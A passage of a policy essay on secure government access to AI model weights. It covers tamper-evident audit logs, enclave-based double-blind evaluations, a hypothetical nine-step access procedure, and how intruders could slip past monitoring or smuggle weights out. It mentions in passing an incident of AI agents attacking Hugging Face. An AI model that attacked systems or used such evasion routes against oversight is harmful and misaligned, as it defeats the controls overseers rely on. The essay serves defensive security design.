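To check a tap, a court requests every record from a certain period from the Log and tries to decrypt each one with that tap's key. Records of other taps produce a wrong checksum, and the court discards them. If the remaining records are numbered 1, 2, 3, 5, record 4 is missing. The court can also compare the records with the police's copy, which would reveal the lost messages that Sherr and colleagues described.

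A dishonest Log could instead drop the latest records, which leaves no gap in the numbers. The Encryptor therefore sends dummy records, called heartbeats, at random times. If it sends an average of λ heartbeats a minute for a tap, the chance that *m* minutes pass without one is *e*<sup>−λ*m*</sup>, where *e* here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. At one heartbeat a minute, a five-minute silence would happen by chance only 0.7 percent of the time.

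The counters let officials count taps without learning who the targets are. Each block records whether a tap has just begun or expired, and whether it collects content or only pen register data. The encryption lets the Log add up the blocks without decrypting them, and only the official doing the count can read the total. Each block also contains a random number and a copy of the previous block's random number. If the Log leaves out a record, the random numbers no longer match and the official notices the gap.

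This amounts to a reconciliation audit that uses only counts. If the count is 12 new taps in a year when the courts authorised 11, the official can repeatedly halve the period to find when the extra one began. Fourteen further queries would narrow a year to less than an hour. The prototype did not test this, because it recorded only calls involving phone numbers on a list of authorised taps.

The prototype did test speed. One PC could produce 30.53 records a second, or about 2.6 million a day. Bates and colleagues assumed that all 20,899 pen register orders reported for 2008 ran at once and that each target had 400 calls a day, as many as a university's main telephone number. At one record per call, that makes 8.4 million records a day, and they concluded that three PCs would be enough.

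The paper's own figures imply closer to 3.2 PCs, or twice that if each call produces one record when it begins and another when it ends. The paper also used a 1,024-bit key for the counters, which is too short by current standards. In its tests, each record took about six times as long to produce with a 2,048-bit key. With these corrections, the country would have needed about 40 ordinary PCs, so cost is still not a serious objection. The estimate leaves out taps on content, which the system could not yet handle, but these were only about 2 percent of orders.

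The system would not have caught the Athens intruders, as Bates and colleagues acknowledge. The rogue software made the switch send calls directly to the shadow phones, so no copy would have reached an Encryptor. An AI developer that borrows the design should put the recorder at the only physical exit from the network that holds the weights, because an intruder could bypass a recorder that depends on a server to report its own activity.

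### Tests that keep both sides' secrets

Evaluators need to keep their questions secret from the developer, which could otherwise train the model on them. Questions about weapons may also be dangerous in themselves. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods do too little to protect evaluators.

A secure enclave can protect both the developer and the government. It is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the machine's operators, and it can issue a signed certificate showing what code it is running. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial by Anthropic, Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

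Anthropic supplied a model, and the institute supplied biology questions and the code for asking them. Both had to approve the code before it ran. Anthropic could read the code but not the questions, and the institute could not see the weights. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours. The trial showed that the two organisations could share control of a test. It did not involve any real secrets, because the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and the questions were also public.

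In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the nonprofit OpenMined reports a later test in which Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the research group AVERI put unpublished questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside enclaves. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers. The test is good evidence that the method works with a commercial model, but weaker evidence that it would withstand a determined attack, because OpenMined wrote the software and does not mention anyone trying to break it.

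The largest models are harder because they run on many chips at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) judged that enclaves on AI chips were better suited to limited checks on a single chip than to proving a whole training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered Nvidia's version of the technology through their ordinary interfaces, so a regulator would need a special arrangement. Tlaie and Farrell also warn that elite attackers might infer secrets from a machine's power use or timing.

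Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal even less, because they let a developer prove a statement about a model without disclosing anything else. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) applies them to an audit of financial risk. Tlaie and Farrell thought it was not yet clear whether such proofs would work for the most advanced language models. A proof that a model scored 12 percent on a test would also not show that the test was a good one.

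### One request from start to finish

Suppose a regulator suspects a new model could help someone attack a power grid. The following procedure is hypothetical but uses the enclave method and the seven controls.

1. The regulator signs an order that names the model, the capability, the form of access and an end date. The developer checks the signature and telephones the regulator on a number it already has.
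2. A court approves the order. The developer may object that the method is unsafe, but it does not decide whether the test is justified.
3. The regulator sends the developer its test code, which will put 500 questions to the model ten times each. The developer confirms that the code does nothing else, without seeing the questions.
4. The developer sets up an enclave on a separate network and loads a version of the model without safeguards. An outside team then tries to get the weights out. If it succeeds, the test waits for a repair.
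5. The enclave issues a certificate that includes a hash, a short value calculated from the model and the code. The regulator compares the model's part with a hash that the developer filed earlier, which makes it harder to substitute a weaker model. It then sends the questions in encrypted form.
6. The test runs. If an answer averages 1,000 tokens of four bytes each, the answers total 20 megabytes, and equipment at the network's exit stops the session at 25. The answers leave encrypted, so the developer cannot check them for hidden pieces of the weights. But even if all 25 megabytes were stolen weights, they would be only about 0.002 percent of a 1.05-terabyte model.
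7. A log outside both organisations records when each session started and ended and how much data left. The regulator, the developer and the court compare it with the order.
8. The regulator scores the answers on a computer with no internet connection and sends the developer its findings. The developer has a week to dispute them.
9. The developer dismantles the enclave and cancels the accounts. Once the time for appeals has passed, the regulator deletes the answers, which might contain usable instructions for an attack. It keeps the scores, the order, the certificate and the log.

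Nobody can prove that the regulator hasn't kept another copy of the answers. An inspector could check its computers, but the developer would still have to trust the regulator to some extent.

Suppose an intruder has taken over the evaluator's computer. Before step 4 there is no enclave to reach, and after step 9 the account no longer works. During the test, the intruder could replace the questions with his own, because the developer cannot read them, and get up to 5,000 answers from a model without safeguards. Those answers could be dangerous, but he would still not have the model.

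The procedure also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may lack people who know how to set up such safeguards, and suggest appointing one employee to coordinate each evaluation. Repeating the procedure should take less work, because the developer can reuse the design without leaving the connection in place.

### Evaluations that need the weights

A fixed list of questions cannot show how a model behaves after someone retrains it. Researchers who study a model's internal calculations also choose each experiment based on the last one, so approving every new piece of code could take months. The developer could instead approve a set of tools in advance and let the evaluators use them freely in a clean room. This increases the risk of a leak, because an evaluator could hide parts of the weights in the results. The developer would have to rely on the exit limit and on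 someone reading the results before releasing them.

Testing a finished model may also come too late. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught incidents like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It was preparing to do this work itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is sound. That point supports letting evaluators follow a model's development, though much of that work involves reading test records and questioning staff, so only some evaluators would need to work with the weights.

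### Secret access

An intelligence agency may want access without the developer's knowledge, for example because it suspects an employee of spying. Asking the developer to approve and log the access could warn the suspect. The agency can reduce this risk by having a judge act as the second organisation and telling only a few cleared employees. A sealed log like the one Bates and colleagues designed would let an inspector check the sessions later, and the company storing the log could not read it.

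If nobody at the developer knows about the agency's access, however, its security staff cannot tell the agency from an intruder. They might investigate the agency's traffic and expose the operation. If someone orders them to ignore that traffic, they will also ignore an intruder who imitates it. None of the seven controls solves this problem.

The agency can often investigate a suspected spy by tapping his phone under an ordinary warrant, without accessing the weights. If it does need secret access to the model, whoever authorises the operation should know that such access makes theft harder to detect.

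### Emergencies

The nine steps might take weeks, but in an emergency a government could have only hours. The regulator and the developer can do some of the work beforehand by agreeing on the test code, exchanging signing keys and telephone numbers, testing the enclave design and rehearsing the procedure. One senior official on each side could then approve the access, with a court reviewing it the next day. The telephone call in step 1 should still take place, because criminals who forge emergency data requests rely on companies skipping that check.

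In many emergencies, the government would need the developer to act, such as by shutting down a model or cutting off a customer, and would not need its own access. The hardest case is a developer that refuses, or whose staff the government cannot trust. Police could then enter the building with a warrant and take control of the machines. This is slower than logging in to a standing account, but a foreign hacker could not do it remotely.
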